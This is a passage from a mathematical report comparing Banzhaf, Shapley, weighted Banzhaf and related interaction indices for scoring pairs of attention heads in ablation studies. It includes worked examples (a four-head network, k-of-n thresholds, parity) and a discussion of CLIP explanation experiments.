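In the four-head network, the mean effects for contexts of size 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1 for the pair C and D, and 0, 0 and −1 for A and B. For A and C they are 0, 1/2 and 0. The indices combine them as follows:

| Index | $W_0$ | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | C and D | A and B | A and C |
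|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chaining | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | −1/2 | 1/6 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.9$ | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 |

All four weightings give the same signs here, although other networks have pairs whose sign depends on the weighting. The sizes differ. Under the Banzhaf index, A and C interact exactly as strongly as A and B, with the opposite sign, but at $p=0.9$ only a ninth as strongly.

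### Owen's multilinear extension

The weighted Banzhaf interaction is the expected group effect when each other component is intact independently with probability $p$. At $p=1/2$, every context is equally likely, and the result is the Banzhaf interaction. For other values of $p$, the easiest way to calculate it is with the multilinear extension, a function that Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972.

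The value function $v$ covers only runs in which each component is either intact or ablated. To extend it, give each component $i$ a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it is intact in a random run. If the components are independent, the probability of a coalition is the product of $x_i$ over its members and $1-x_i$ over everyone else. The multilinear extension is the expected score of such a run:

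$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N} v(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-x_i).$$

When every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, only one coalition is possible and $f$ equals that coalition's value. Between these points, $f$ changes linearly with each variable when the others are fixed, which is why it is called multilinear.

The four-head network succeeds with the coalitions ACD, BCD and ABCD. Writing each head's letter for its probability, the expected score is

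$$ACD(1-B)+BCD(1-A)+ABCD=ACD+BCD-ABCD.$$

This is the same polynomial of Möbius coefficients, but its variables can now take any value from 0 to 1. The network succeeds in 3/16 of runs when every probability is 1/2, and in about 80 percent when every probability is 0.9.

Because $f$ is linear in $x_i$, its slope in that direction is the value at $x_i=1$ minus the value at $x_i=0$. This is the expected contribution of component $i$. Taking the slope of this difference in the direction of $x_j$ gives four terms: the expected score with both components intact, minus the two expected scores with only one intact, plus the expected score with neither. That is the expected pair effect. Setting all the remaining probabilities to $p$ gives

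$$I_p(\{i,j\})=\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(p,\dots,p).$$

For a larger group, we differentiate once for each member. In the example, differentiating by C and D leaves $A+B-AB$, so that pair scores $2p-p^2$. The pair A and B scores $-p^2$, and the pair A and C scores $p-p^2$.

Differentiation also removes the group's own variables from the polynomial. Marichal and Mathonet (2014) point out in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* that the score therefore does not depend on how often the group's members are intact. A researcher can keep the other heads intact 90 percent of the time and still run the four states of a chosen pair equally often.

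In Möbius terms, each extra component multiplies a set's contribution by $p$ instead of by one half, so a set of size $r$ contributes $p^{r-s}$ times its coefficient. For a chain of ten heads with a total worth of 1, each pair scores $p^8$, which is 0.004 at $p=1/2$ and 0.43 at $p=0.9$.

Marichal and Mathonet also give a formula for moving from one probability to another without new runs. For a common probability, it reads

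$$I_q(S)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}(q-p)^{r-s}\,I_p(R).$$

At $p=0.9$, the score for A and B is $-1/4+0.4(-1/2-1/2)+0.16(-1)=-0.81$, calculated from the Banzhaf scores of the pair, the two triples that contain it and the full set. A pair's score changes with $p$ only because of interactions in larger groups that contain the pair. In the three-person majority vote, where the triple scores −2, each pair scores $1-2p$.

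### One shared probability or many separate ones

If we have no good reason to prefer one value of $p$, we can average over all of them. The result depends on whether the components share one unknown probability or each have their own.

With a shared probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is the Shapley interaction:

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S)=\int_0^1 I_p(S)\,dp.$$

To prove this, it is enough to average the weight of one context. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, do so with a standard integral:

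$$\int_0^1 p^t(1-p)^{m-t}\,dp=\frac{t!\,(m-t)!}{(m+1)!}=\frac{1}{(m+1)\binom{m}{t}}.$$

The right-hand side is the Shapley weight. The same result follows without calculus. Suppose each of the $m$ other components gets its own uniform random number and stays intact if that number is below $p$. Together with $p$, this makes $m+1$ uniform numbers, so $p$ is equally likely to have any rank among them. The number of intact components is therefore equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $m$, and by symmetry all contexts of the same size are equally likely.

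For C and D, the integral of $2p-p^2$ is 2/3, and for A and B, the integral of $-p^2$ is −1/3, matching the table.

Now suppose that each component has its own probability, drawn uniformly and independently of the others. The expected pair effect is linear in each of these probabilities, so averaging replaces each one with its mean, 1/2. Marichal and Mathonet show that the result is the Banzhaf interaction. They also show that any other distribution with mean 1/2 gives the same score, and that distributions with mean $p$ give the weighted Banzhaf interaction at $p$.

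The two averages differ because a shared probability makes the components correlated. For C and D, both methods average $A+B-AB$, where $A$ and $B$ each have mean 1/2. With separate probabilities, the mean of $AB$ is 1/4, so the average is 3/4. With a shared probability $p$, the mean of $AB$ is the mean of $p^2$, which is 1/3, so the average is 2/3. As an ablation procedure, Shapley's weighting picks a level of damage at random and then ablates components to reach it. In a large network, Banzhaf's weighting nearly always ablates about half of the other components.

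Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu use the integral to speed up explanations of decision trees, where the players are input features. They use Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces the sum over contexts with a weighted average of weighted Banzhaf interactions at a few chosen values of $p$. In the four-head network, every pair score is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in $p$, so two values are enough, and the plain average of the scores at $p\approx0.211$ and $p\approx0.789$ is exactly the Shapley interaction. For large tree models, Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values reach the limit of machine precision. Their method calculated pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times faster than the standard TreeSHAP algorithm.

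The speed comes partly from the structure of trees, which makes each weighted Banzhaf score quick to calculate exactly. A network lacks this structure, so its scores at each $p$ must come from ablation runs. Still, anyone who has measured a pair at several values of $p$ can estimate its Shapley interaction from the same data.

### Beta densities

Averaging with a non-uniform density over $p$ gives further indices. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for each group size $s$, every cardinal-probabilistic index corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over $p$. The Banzhaf index puts all the probability on $p = 1/2$, the Shapley index spreads it evenly, and the chaining index has density $s\,p^{s-1}$. The chaining density fits the random restoration order because, if each component returns at a uniform random time, $s\,p^{s-1}$ is the density of the time at which the last of $s$ members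 returns.

The theorem covers rules that apply to networks of every size and give the same scores when someone adds components that do nothing. A rule made for one network need not meet this condition. For example, a rule that always leaves exactly half of the other heads intact puts all its weight on one context size, which no mixture of values of $p$ can do, though the Banzhaf weighting comes close in a large network.

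Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, use beta densities, which have two adjustable parameters and lead to weights in closed form. With the density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, the weight of one context is

$$w_t=\frac{B(a+t,\;b+m-t)}{B(a,b)},\qquad B(x,y)=\int_0^1 p^{x-1}(1-p)^{y-1}\,dp.$$

Kwon and Zou define the score for single players, and the formula here extends it to groups. The integral need not be calculated afresh for each size. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives a recurrence for single players, which in the present notation becomes

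$$w_t=w_{t-1}\,\frac{a+t-1}{b+m-t}.$$

Setting $a=b=1$ makes the density uniform and gives the Shapley weights. Raising $a$ and $b$ together concentrates the density around 1/2, so the scores approach the Banzhaf index. Raising only $a$ shifts weight to large contexts, and setting $a=s$ and $b=1$ gives the chaining index.

The order of the parameters can cause confusion. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) describes the score as drawing $p$ from a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution and then including each other player with probability $p$. Kwon and Zou write the parameters in the opposite order, so their Beta(4, 1) score favours small coalitions, whereas drawing $p$ from a standard Beta(4, 1) distribution favours large ones.

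Kwon and Zou wanted to favour small coalitions because their players are training examples and a coalition's value is the performance of a model trained on it. They mislabelled a tenth of 200 examples. In small training sets, correctly labelled examples contributed clearly more than mislabelled ones. Beyond 150 examples, the 95 percent confidence bands of the two groups overlapped in every dataset. This is a good reason to favour small coalitions when valuing data, but it does not apply to ablation, because a model trained on 20 examples has adapted to those 20, while a network left with 20 heads keeps the weights it learned with all its heads present.

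### What high and low probabilities measure

At $p=1$, the score is the group's effect with everything else intact, which is what double-ablation experiments usually measure. Fujimoto and colleagues call this the external interaction index. At $p=0$, everything else is ablated, and the score is the group's Möbius coefficient, the internal interaction index. When $p$ is close to 0 or 1, a few of the other components can be in the opposite state from the rest. For example, for a pair of heads in a network with 144 heads, setting $p=0.99$ ablates an average of 1.4 of the other 142, and none in 24 percent of runs.

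At high $p$, the index measures the pair's joint effect in a nearly normal network, while at low $p$ it measures their joint effect with most other components ablated, which is almost zero for a pair in a long chain. Some interactions vanish at both extremes. In the four-head network, A and C score $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. They have no joint effect when everything is intact, because B can replace A, or when everything else is ablated, because the chain also needs D.

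Backups generally become harder to detect as $p$ rises. Suppose a task needs any one of three identical heads. Any two of them show redundancy only when the third is ablated, so their interaction is $-(1-p)$. This is −0.5 under the Banzhaf index, −0.1 at $p=0.9$ and 0 in the usual double-ablation experiment. A researcher looking for hidden backups therefore has a reason to ablate many components at once.

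### The case against half-ablated networks

The main objection to using the Banzhaf index in ablation studies is that it provides little information about how a network normally works. In the 144-head network, about 96 percent of a pair's contexts leave between 59 and 83 of the other 142 heads intact. The context with all 142 intact has a Banzhaf weight of about $2\times10^{-43}$. Its Shapley weight is 1/143, and about a tenth of the total Shapley weight goes to contexts with at least 90 percent of the other heads intact.

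If the model cannot do its task with half its heads missing, most pair effects in the Banzhaf average are close to zero or reflect the odd behaviour of a broken model. For example, every pair in the ten-head chain is essential to the normal model but has almost no Banzhaf interaction.

There is evidence that heavy ablation changes networks in this way. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) presents COAR, a method that estimates the effects of components from runs with random subsets ablated. In all three test settings, ablating a larger fraction of components lowered both accuracy and the correlation between the outputs of the ablated and original models. According to the paper, a model with too many components missing no longer represents the original, and the tolerable fraction depends on the architecture and the task. For example, vision transformers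 withstand zero ablation better than ResNets, an older type of image network. Whether ablating half the components is acceptable may therefore vary by model, and a researcher can check this by plotting performance against the fraction ablated.

The usual reply is to keep the weighted Banzhaf form and raise $p$. Marichal and Mathonet give a general reason for unequal weights: some coalitions may matter more because they are more likely to form. For voters, $p$ can describe how often people actually support proposals. For a network in ordinary use, though, the only coalition that ever forms is the complete one. Taken literally, the argument leads to $p=1$, where the score depends on a single context and many backups are invisible. A value such as 0.9 is a compromise between staying close to the normal model and seeing what happens when other parts fail. No theorem determines where the compromise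 should lie. (Noise in the measured scores can be a separate reason to choose unequal weights.)

### A test on CLIP

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) tested several values of $p$ on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. The players are image patches and text tokens rather than network components. The researchers also worried about straying too far from normal operation, because hiding most of the input makes an image unrecognisable and a caption ambiguous.

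Their method, FIxLIP, keeps each patch and token with probability $p$, records CLIP's similarity score, and repeats this for many random masks. It then fits a polynomial with one term for each player and one for each pair by least squares. This extends the equal-weight fit behind Faith-Banzhaf: for a general $p$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{M\subseteq N}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\bigl(v(M)-g(M)\bigr)^2,$$

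where $M$ is the set of visible players and $g$ the polynomial. The coefficients of the pairs in the best fit are their weighted Banzhaf interactions. To obtain the weighted Banzhaf value of a single player, one adds $p$ times the sum of its pair coefficients to its own coefficient.

Independent masking also saves computation. CLIP encodes images and texts separately, so Baniecki and colleagues could encode a set of masked images and a set of masked texts, then compare every image with every text. A thousand of each would give a million similarity scores from 2,000 encodings. They did not know how to divide the weights between image and text for their version with Shapley interactions, so they used ordinary sampling there. The running times were similar, but the weighted Banzhaf versions had a budget of $2^{21}$ scores (about 2.1 million), while the Shapley version had $2^{17}$ (about 131,000),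 a sixteenth as many.

The first test used 1,000 image–caption pairs. For each possible number of visible players, the researchers used the fitted polynomial to search for the sets with the highest and lowest predicted similarity. They then measured CLIP's actual scores on these sets. A good explanation produces a large gap between the resulting insertion and deletion curves. The fit with $p=0.7$ did better when up to half of the input was hidden, and the fit with $p=0.3$ did better when more than half was hidden.

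This is expected, since each explanation is most accurate on the kinds of masks that were most common when it was fitted. The result confirms that $p$ controls which inputs the explanation describes well, but it does not show which inputs matter. The evidence for high values is clearer when explanations are tested on masks drawn at a different $p$. Explanations fitted at $p=0.7$ predicted similarity on masks drawn at $p=0.3$ much better than those fitted at $p=0.3$ did on masks drawn at $p=0.7$.

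The second test was a pointing game, in which the correct sign of each interaction is known. Baniecki and colleagues combined photographs of four different objects into one picture and paired it with a text naming up to four of them. An explanation should give positive interactions between a word and the patches showing its object, and negative ones between the word and the other patches. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the correct sign. These are the mean scores for texts naming all four objects, for two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 (49 patches per image) and ViT-B/16 (196 patches).

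| Weighting | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.3$ | .81 | .77 |
| Banzhaf, $p=0.5$ | .83 | .81 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.7$ | .85 | .78 |
| Shapley interactions | .86 | .79 |

On ViT-B/32, scores rise with $p$, as expected from the objection to half-ablation. On ViT-B/16, equal weights score highest, both overall and for texts naming one, two or three objects. The differences are small compared with the variation between inputs, whose standard deviation is .05 to .07. The 500 inputs also came from only ten combinations of objects, so they amount to fewer than 500 independent samples.

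The Shapley version scored highest on ViT-B/32 despite using far fewer evaluations. This version may be the least-squares variant proposed by Tsai and colleagues rather than the plain Shapley interaction index. With equal numbers of evaluations it might have scored even higher, so the experiment gives no reason to think that weighted Banzhaf interactions are more accurate. Their advantage here is that they take less computation to sample. Including pair terms mattered far more than the choice of weighting. Methods that scored only single patches and tokens reached at most .37 on ViT-B/32.

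The evidence for attention heads is indirect, because hiding a patch changes the input to an intact network, while ablating a head changes the computation itself. The two may push a model away from normal behaviour at different rates. The CLIP results still justify trying more than one value of $p$, because the best value differed even between two versions of the same model.

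## How the weighting changes which pairs look synergistic

Whether the choice of weights matters for a pair depends on how its joint effect changes as more of the other components are intact. The effect by context size, $d_t$ (the mean pair effect with $t$ other components intact), records this change. The two main indices average it as follows:

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=0}^{n-2}d_t,\qquad I_B=\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\sum_{t=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{t}\,d_t .$$

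Shapley's weights treat all $n-1$ numbers in this list alike, while Banzhaf's favour the middle, because most contexts are of middling size.

Researchers who study how networks combine their inputs already use this list under another name. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) defines the "multi-order interaction" of two input variables as their mean joint effect over all contexts of $m$ variables, which is $d_m$. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applies it to networks that process graphs and notes that the Shapley interaction index splits into these terms. (In both papers, "order" means the size of the context. Elsewhere it often means the size of the group that receives the score.)

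If none of the $d_t$ in a pair's list is negative, no index in the family that Fujimoto and colleagues describe can make the pair look redundant. If the list contains both signs, some weighting gives a positive score and another a negative one, because a researcher can put nearly all the weight on a single size. None of the lists in the four-head network contains both signs, which is why all the indices agreed about its pairs.

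### Four components are the minimum

A pair has the same Banzhaf and Shapley scores in any network of up to three components. With two components, the pair has only one context. With three, it has two contexts, one of size 0 and one of size 1, and both indices give each of them half the weight.

With four components, the three sizes have one, two and one contexts. Banzhaf weights them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while Shapley gives each 1/3. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

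$$I_B-I_{\mathrm{Sh}}=-\frac{d_0-2d_1+d_2}{12}.$$

The numerator is the Möbius coefficient of the full set of four, so it is the same for every pair. In the four-head network this coefficient is −1, so every pair's Banzhaf score is 1/12 higher than its Shapley score. For example, A and B have a Banzhaf score of −1/4 and a Shapley score of −1/3.

A similar argument, made here, covers larger networks. Both weightings are symmetric around the middle size, so they give the same average whenever $d_t$ is a straight line in $t$. A set $R$ of $r$ components that includes the pair contributes its Möbius coefficient to a context only when the other $r-2$ members are all present. Its contribution to $d_t$ is therefore

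$$a(R)\,\binom{t}{r-2}\Big/\binom{n-2}{r-2}.$$

This is constant for $r=2$, a straight line for $r=3$ and a curve for $r \geq 4$. If none of a network's nonzero Möbius coefficients involves more than three heads, the two indices give every pair the same score, even if the network has hundreds of heads.

For the signs to differ, the middle of the list must point the other way from its ends. With four components, Shapley is positive and Banzhaf negative when $d_1$ is negative and its size lies between half of $d_0+d_2$ and the whole of it. The list 1, −1.5, 1 meets this condition:

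$$I_B=\frac{1-3+1}{4}=-0.25,\qquad I_{\mathrm{Sh}}=\frac{1-1.5+1}{3}\approx 0.17 .$$

Banzhaf's and Shapley's weights can disagree about every pair of heads, even in a network where restoring a head never lowers the score. In a constructed example, a network with four interchangeable heads scores 0, 0.5, 2, 2 and 3 when none, one, two, three and four of them are intact. The second head adds 1 more than the first, the third adds 1.5 less than the second, and the fourth adds 1 more than the third. All six pairs are redundant under Banzhaf's weights and synergistic under Shapley's.

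The weighted Banzhaf score for this list is $1-5p+5p^2$. It is negative for $p$ between about 0.28 and 0.72 and positive on either side, so a researcher who keeps 80 percent of the other heads intact would get the same sign as the Shapley score. In general, as $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the weighted score changes sign no more often than the list does, which is a standard property of binomial averages.

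### When all of $r$ components are required

Suppose the network scores 1 when a certain $r$ components are all intact and 0 otherwise. Any two of these components have a joint effect of 1 in contexts that contain the other $r-2$, and no joint effect elsewhere. The Banzhaf score of the pair is $1/2^{r-2}$, by the halving rule that Patel and colleagues prove for such chains.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the Shapley score's weights by treating the pair as one item, shuffling it among the other components, and taking everything ahead of it as the context. The chain then has $r-1$ items, and the context contains the rest of the chain only if the pair comes last among them, which happens with probability $1/(r-1)$.

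| Components required | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.000004 |
| Shapley | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.053 |

The gap is large enough to change rankings. Suppose a network has a ten-head chain worth 1 and two other heads that add 0.05 when both are intact, regardless of which other heads are running. This weak pair scores 0.05 under both weightings. Any pair in the chain scores 0.004 under Banzhaf's weights and 0.111 under Shapley's, so the weak pair ranks far above the chain's pairs under Banzhaf and below them under Shapley.

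The choice of weighting can also change the sign of the score. In another example constructed for this report, the ten-head chain's performance is 0.05 higher whenever at least one of two particular heads is intact. Those two heads are then slight backups for each other as well as links in the chain. Their joint effect is −0.05 in every context except the complete one, where it is 0.95. The Banzhaf score is −0.046 and the Shapley score is 0.061. A researcher who uses Banzhaf's equal weights would report a weakly redundant pair, although removing either head from the normal network destroys nearly all of its performance.

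Dhamdhere and colleagues complain instead that Shapley scores for chains are too large. When all $n$ components are required, the scores of all pairs add up to $n/2$, although the network's value is only 1. For ten heads the total is 5. Banzhaf's equal weights give a total of 45/256, or 0.18, which is too small. Their own index, Shapley–Taylor, divides the 1 equally among the 45 pairs when it scores groups of up to two. For deciding whether two heads depend on each other, however, a pair's score relative to other pairs is more useful than the total, so Shapley's slow decline with chain length is the better property.

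### When any $k$ of $n$ components suffice

Now let the network score 1 when at least $k$ of its $n$ components are intact, no matter which. Each component can stand in for any other, but the network also needs several of them at once. The pair effect depends only on the size of the context:

- With $k-2$ others intact, the network needs both members of the pair, so the effect is +1.
- With $k-1$ others intact, either member is enough, so the effect is $1-1-1+0=-1$.
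- With any other number intact, the pair either cannot reach the threshold or is not needed, and the effect is 0.

For $k$ from 2 to $n-1$, both of the non-zero sizes occur. Shapley weights them equally, so every pair scores exactly 0. Banzhaf weights them by the number of contexts:

$$I_B=\frac{\binom{n-2}{k-2}-\binom{n-2}{k-1}}{2^{n-2}}.$$

Since the second binomial coefficient is $(n-k)/(k-1)$ times the first, the score is negative when $2k<n+1$, zero when $2k=n+1$ and positive when $2k>n+1$. Patel and colleagues put the boundary for the same function at $2k=n+3$, but the direct count here does not support that. Under their rule, the pairs in a three-person majority vote would be redundant, whereas Marichal and Mathonet calculate a Banzhaf score of 0 for each pair.

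The same count works for a general $p$. The weighted Banzhaf score is negative when $k<1+(n-1)p$ and positive when $k$ is larger. These are the scores for ten components:

| Components needed, $k$ | Banzhaf | Shapley | Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.004 | −0.111 | about 0 |
| 3 | −0.078 | 0 | about 0 |
| 5 | −0.055 | 0 | −0.004 |
| 6 | +0.055 | 0 | −0.028 |
| 8 | +0.078 | 0 | −0.234 |
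| 9 | +0.027 | 0 | −0.048 |
| 10 | +0.004 | +0.111 | +0.430 |

In the row for $k=8$, when half of the components are ablated, the network is usually well short of eight intact components, so restoring one makes the next more likely to matter. When 90 percent are intact, the network usually has spare components, and each one makes the next less likely to matter. Both descriptions are correct for their own contexts, but the positive Banzhaf score would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the normal model has backups, because the normal model can lose any two components without harm.

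Patel and colleagues use this function to argue that the Shapley interaction index is misleading. Dhamdhere and colleagues make the same argument with majority votes, where they call the zero scores unexpected. They are right that a reader could mistake a zero for an absence of interaction. But the Banzhaf index also gives zeros for every simple majority with an odd number of voters, including the three-person vote that Dhamdhere and colleagues single out.

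Replacing Shapley with another fixed weighting does not solve the problem either. For pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index with a maximum group size of two gives context size $t$ a total weight of $2(n-1-t)/[n(n-1)]$, which declines linearly with $t$. The +1 effect occurs at the smaller of the two context sizes, so it always gets more weight than the −1 effect. Every pair therefore scores $2/[n(n-1)]$, or +0.022 for ten components, at every $k$ from 2 to 9. The chaining index has the same weights in reverse order and gives every pair −0.022. (The comparison with chaining is this report's own.) At every $k$ in this range, the same ten components are synergistic under Shapley–Taylor, redundant under chaining and non-interacting under Shapley.

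### The ends of the list against the middle

The zeros have a general cause. Let $g(s)$ be the score of a network with $s$ of its $n$ interchangeable components intact. Then $d_t=g(t+2)-2g(t+1)+g(t)$, which is what the second of two added components contributes minus what the first contributes. When one adds up all the $d_t$, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}=\frac{[g(n)-g(n-1)]-[g(1)-g(0)]}{n-1}.$$

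The Shapley score of a pair compares what a component adds to an otherwise complete network with what it adds to an empty one. In the $k$-of-$n$ network, both contributions are 0 unless $k$ is 1 or $n$. What the component adds to partly complete networks does not affect the score.

The formula, derived here, also applies to networks whose components differ. If $g(s)$ is the mean score over all coalitions of size $s$, the right-hand side is the average of the Shapley scores of all pairs. For the four-head network, the complete network scores 1, the three-head coalitions average 1/2, and single heads and the empty network score 0. The average is $(1/2-0)/3=1/6$, which is correct. A researcher can therefore find the average Shapley pair score from only $2n+2$ runs: the complete network, each single ablation, the empty network and each component on its own. For the 144 heads of BERT this means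 290 runs. These runs show whether pairs will look synergistic or redundant on average under Shapley's weights, but they give no information about individual pairs.

In an example from Tsai and colleagues, this dependence on the ends reverses the sign. Eleven members of a family can each manage a wind turbine. One member alone earns 3 units and pays no building costs, because the family already owns one turbine. When $x\ge2$ members take part, they earn $3x$ and pay building costs of $x+2\ln(x+1)$. (The printed formula for the total has a sign error, but these costs reproduce the published scores.) Each further turbine costs less to build than the last, so Tsai and colleagues expect pairs to be synergistic. The Banzhaf score is +0.09, as expected, but the Shapley score is −0.12.

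The difference comes from the weight on the first effect, which is −4.20 because two members together lose the free turbine. The effect then jumps to +2.62 and falls gradually from +0.13 to +0.02 over the remaining eight sizes. Shapley gives the first effect a weight of 1/10, which is enough for it to outweigh the nine positive ones, while Banzhaf gives it only 1/512. The formula for the ends gives the same result, since the first member adds 3 and the last adds 1.83, making the Shapley score $-1.17/10$.

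Tsai and colleagues' other example, the team of eleven whose members get in each other's way, works similarly. If each pair's conflict reduces output by 0.1 units, the first person adds nothing, because one person alone produces nothing, and the eleventh adds nothing, because conflicts with the other ten cancel the one unit that person brings. So the Shapley pair score is 0. The Banzhaf score is −0.11, close to a conflict's actual effect of −0.1.

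In both examples the empty context is peculiar, and the Banzhaf index does better because it gives that context almost no weight. An ablation study may have the same problem, since a network with every head removed can behave oddly. But the index also gives almost no weight to the opposite extreme, the complete network. Whether this weighting helps or harms depends on which extreme has the information the researcher wants.

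### How narrow the Banzhaf contexts become

In a large network, as the 144-head example showed, nearly all Banzhaf contexts leave about half of the other heads intact. The number of intact components in a random context has a mean of $(n-2)/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-2}/2$. As the network grows, the spread grows much more slowly than the range of possible sizes:

| Components | Others | Range of intact others in most contexts | Share of contexts in this range | Range as a share of the others |
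|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 to 6 | 93% | 25% to 75% |
| 144 | 142 | 59 to 83 | 96% | 42% to 58% |
| 1,152 | 1,150 | 541 to 609 | 96% | 47% to 53% |

With 144 heads, sizes 59 to 83 are 25 of the 143 possible context sizes, so they have about 17 percent of the Shapley weight. The remaining sizes have the other 83 percent of the Shapley weight but less than 4 percent of the Banzhaf weight. By this report's calculation, contexts with at least 90 percent of the other heads intact have about $10^{-24}$ of the Banzhaf weight.

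If two heads in this network depend on each other completely when at least 90 of the other 142 are intact, and have no joint effect otherwise, their Shapley score is 53/143, or 0.37. Their Banzhaf score is about 0.001. At $p=0.9$, their weighted Banzhaf score is practically 1, because nearly all contexts then have more than 115 heads intact.

In a large network, a weighted Banzhaf score is therefore close to $d_t$ at $t\approx p(n-2)$, provided that $d_t$ changes slowly near that size. Scores at several values of $p$ trace a slightly smoothed version of the whole curve of $d_t$ against $t$. The score at $p=1/2$ gives one point on this curve, and the Shapley score gives the curve's average height.

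How much this matters in practice depends on how interaction strength varies with context size in real networks. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that input variables interact strongly in small and large contexts but much more weakly in medium-sized ones, across networks with different architectures and kinds of training data. The paper also derives a theoretical curve for how easily a network learns interactions at each context size, which closely matches the measurements. If attention heads followed the same pattern, Banzhaf scores would tend to be small even for pairs with strong joint effects in small or large contexts, and those contexts would dominate the Shapley scores.

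Like the CLIP results, this is only indirect evidence about attention heads. The pattern also depends on training, and the paper describes deliberately changing which context sizes its networks relied on. So a researcher has to measure the shape for a new model rather than assume it.

### Can one signed score separate the mechanisms?

Aghilar and colleagues make the more radical objection that a single signed score for a pair mixes up different mechanisms, and that choosing better weights therefore cannot help. Their proof uses a parity function of three inputs. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. The players are the inputs, and ablating an input replaces it with a coin flip.

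If even one of the three inputs is a coin flip, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $v=1/2$. When all three are intact, $v$ is the correct output, 0 or 1. Two inputs therefore have no joint effect while the third is ablated. When the third is intact, the effect is

$$v-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac12=v-\tfrac12,$$

which is +1/2 if the correct output is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. Aghilar and colleagues show that the Shapley pair score is +1/4 or −1/4, and that adding inputs which do not affect the output leaves it unchanged.

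The Banzhaf index gives the same scores, since the third input is intact in half of all contexts. The scores must match because no Möbius coefficient in the example involves more than three inputs. For a general $p$ the score is $\pm p/2$. Other weights change the score's size, but they cannot change its sign or show that the effect is a joint effect of three inputs.

The theorem also covers indices that separate the effects of triples from those of pairs, such as Shapley–Taylor, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, and Faith-Shap, a least-squares index from Tsai and colleagues. If the researcher lets these indices score groups of three or more, every pair scores 0 and the triple scores ±1/2. If the maximum group size is two, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair a third of the triple's coefficient, or ±1/6, and Faith-Shap gives each pair ±1/4. Aghilar and colleagues say these indices give every pair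 a score of 0 and so hide the interaction altogether, but the pairs score 0 only when the triple has its own score.

The changing sign, seemingly the most damaging part of the example, comes from the value function. The same three inputs, combined in the same way, appear synergistic for half of the possible combinations of input values and redundant for the other half. Aghilar and colleagues calculate the pair scores from the raw output, where higher is not better when the correct answer is 0. They calculate the scores for their own method from the squared error, which is 1/2 on average when any input is missing and 0 when all three are intact. If $v$ is the negative of this error for the pair scores too, the function becomes a chain of three worth 1/2. By this report's calculation, every pair then scores +1/4 for every combination of input values under both indices, which correctly identifies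 synergy.

The remaining objection is that a pair score does not show how many other components are involved. Two inputs that raise the score by 1/4 on their own would receive the same +1/4 as two members of this triple. Aghilar and colleagues themselves write that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. The $k$-of-$n$ network is arguably better evidence for their general point, because each pair there is synergistic in some contexts and redundant in others, and these effects cancel in a single signed number.

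Their alternative, which they also apply to heads in GPT-2, reports extremes instead of averages. A pair's synergy is its largest positive effect in any context, and its redundancy is the size of its largest negative one. Any pair in the $k$-of-$n$ network gets 1 for both, so nothing cancels. However, a pair that interacts in one context out of a million scores the same as one that interacts in all of them. Finding the extreme also requires testing the context where it occurs, which is feasible for ten components but not for 144. Noise also tends to make the largest of many measured values too large.

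Aghilar and colleagues also give each single component three scores. Its uniqueness is the least it adds in any context, its redundancy is what it adds on its own minus that minimum, and its synergy is the most it adds in any context minus what it adds on its own. In the parity example, each input scores 0, 0 and 1/2, as it should. We also applied the scores to the four-head network, where they fail to separate the two mechanisms. Head A adds 0 on its own, at least 0 and at most 1, so it scores 0, 0 and 1. Head C gets the same scores, even though A is a backup and C is an essential link, because A's redundancy with B appears only when C and D are intact. The Banzhaf pair scores do distinguish the two mechanisms, with −1/4 for A and B and 3/4 for C and D.

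A less drastic reply to the objection is to report the list of $d_t$ values itself. In the $k$-of-$n$ network, the list has +1 at size $k-2$ and −1 at size $k-1$, so it shows both mechanisms and the threshold between them. For the parity function with its three inputs, the list for the squared error is 0, 1/2, which shows that the pair interacts only when the third input is present. A standalone pair worth 1/4 has the list 1/4, 1/4. The list is also enough to compute the Banzhaf score, the Shapley score or any other score with weights based on size, so readers who disagree about the weights can apply their own.

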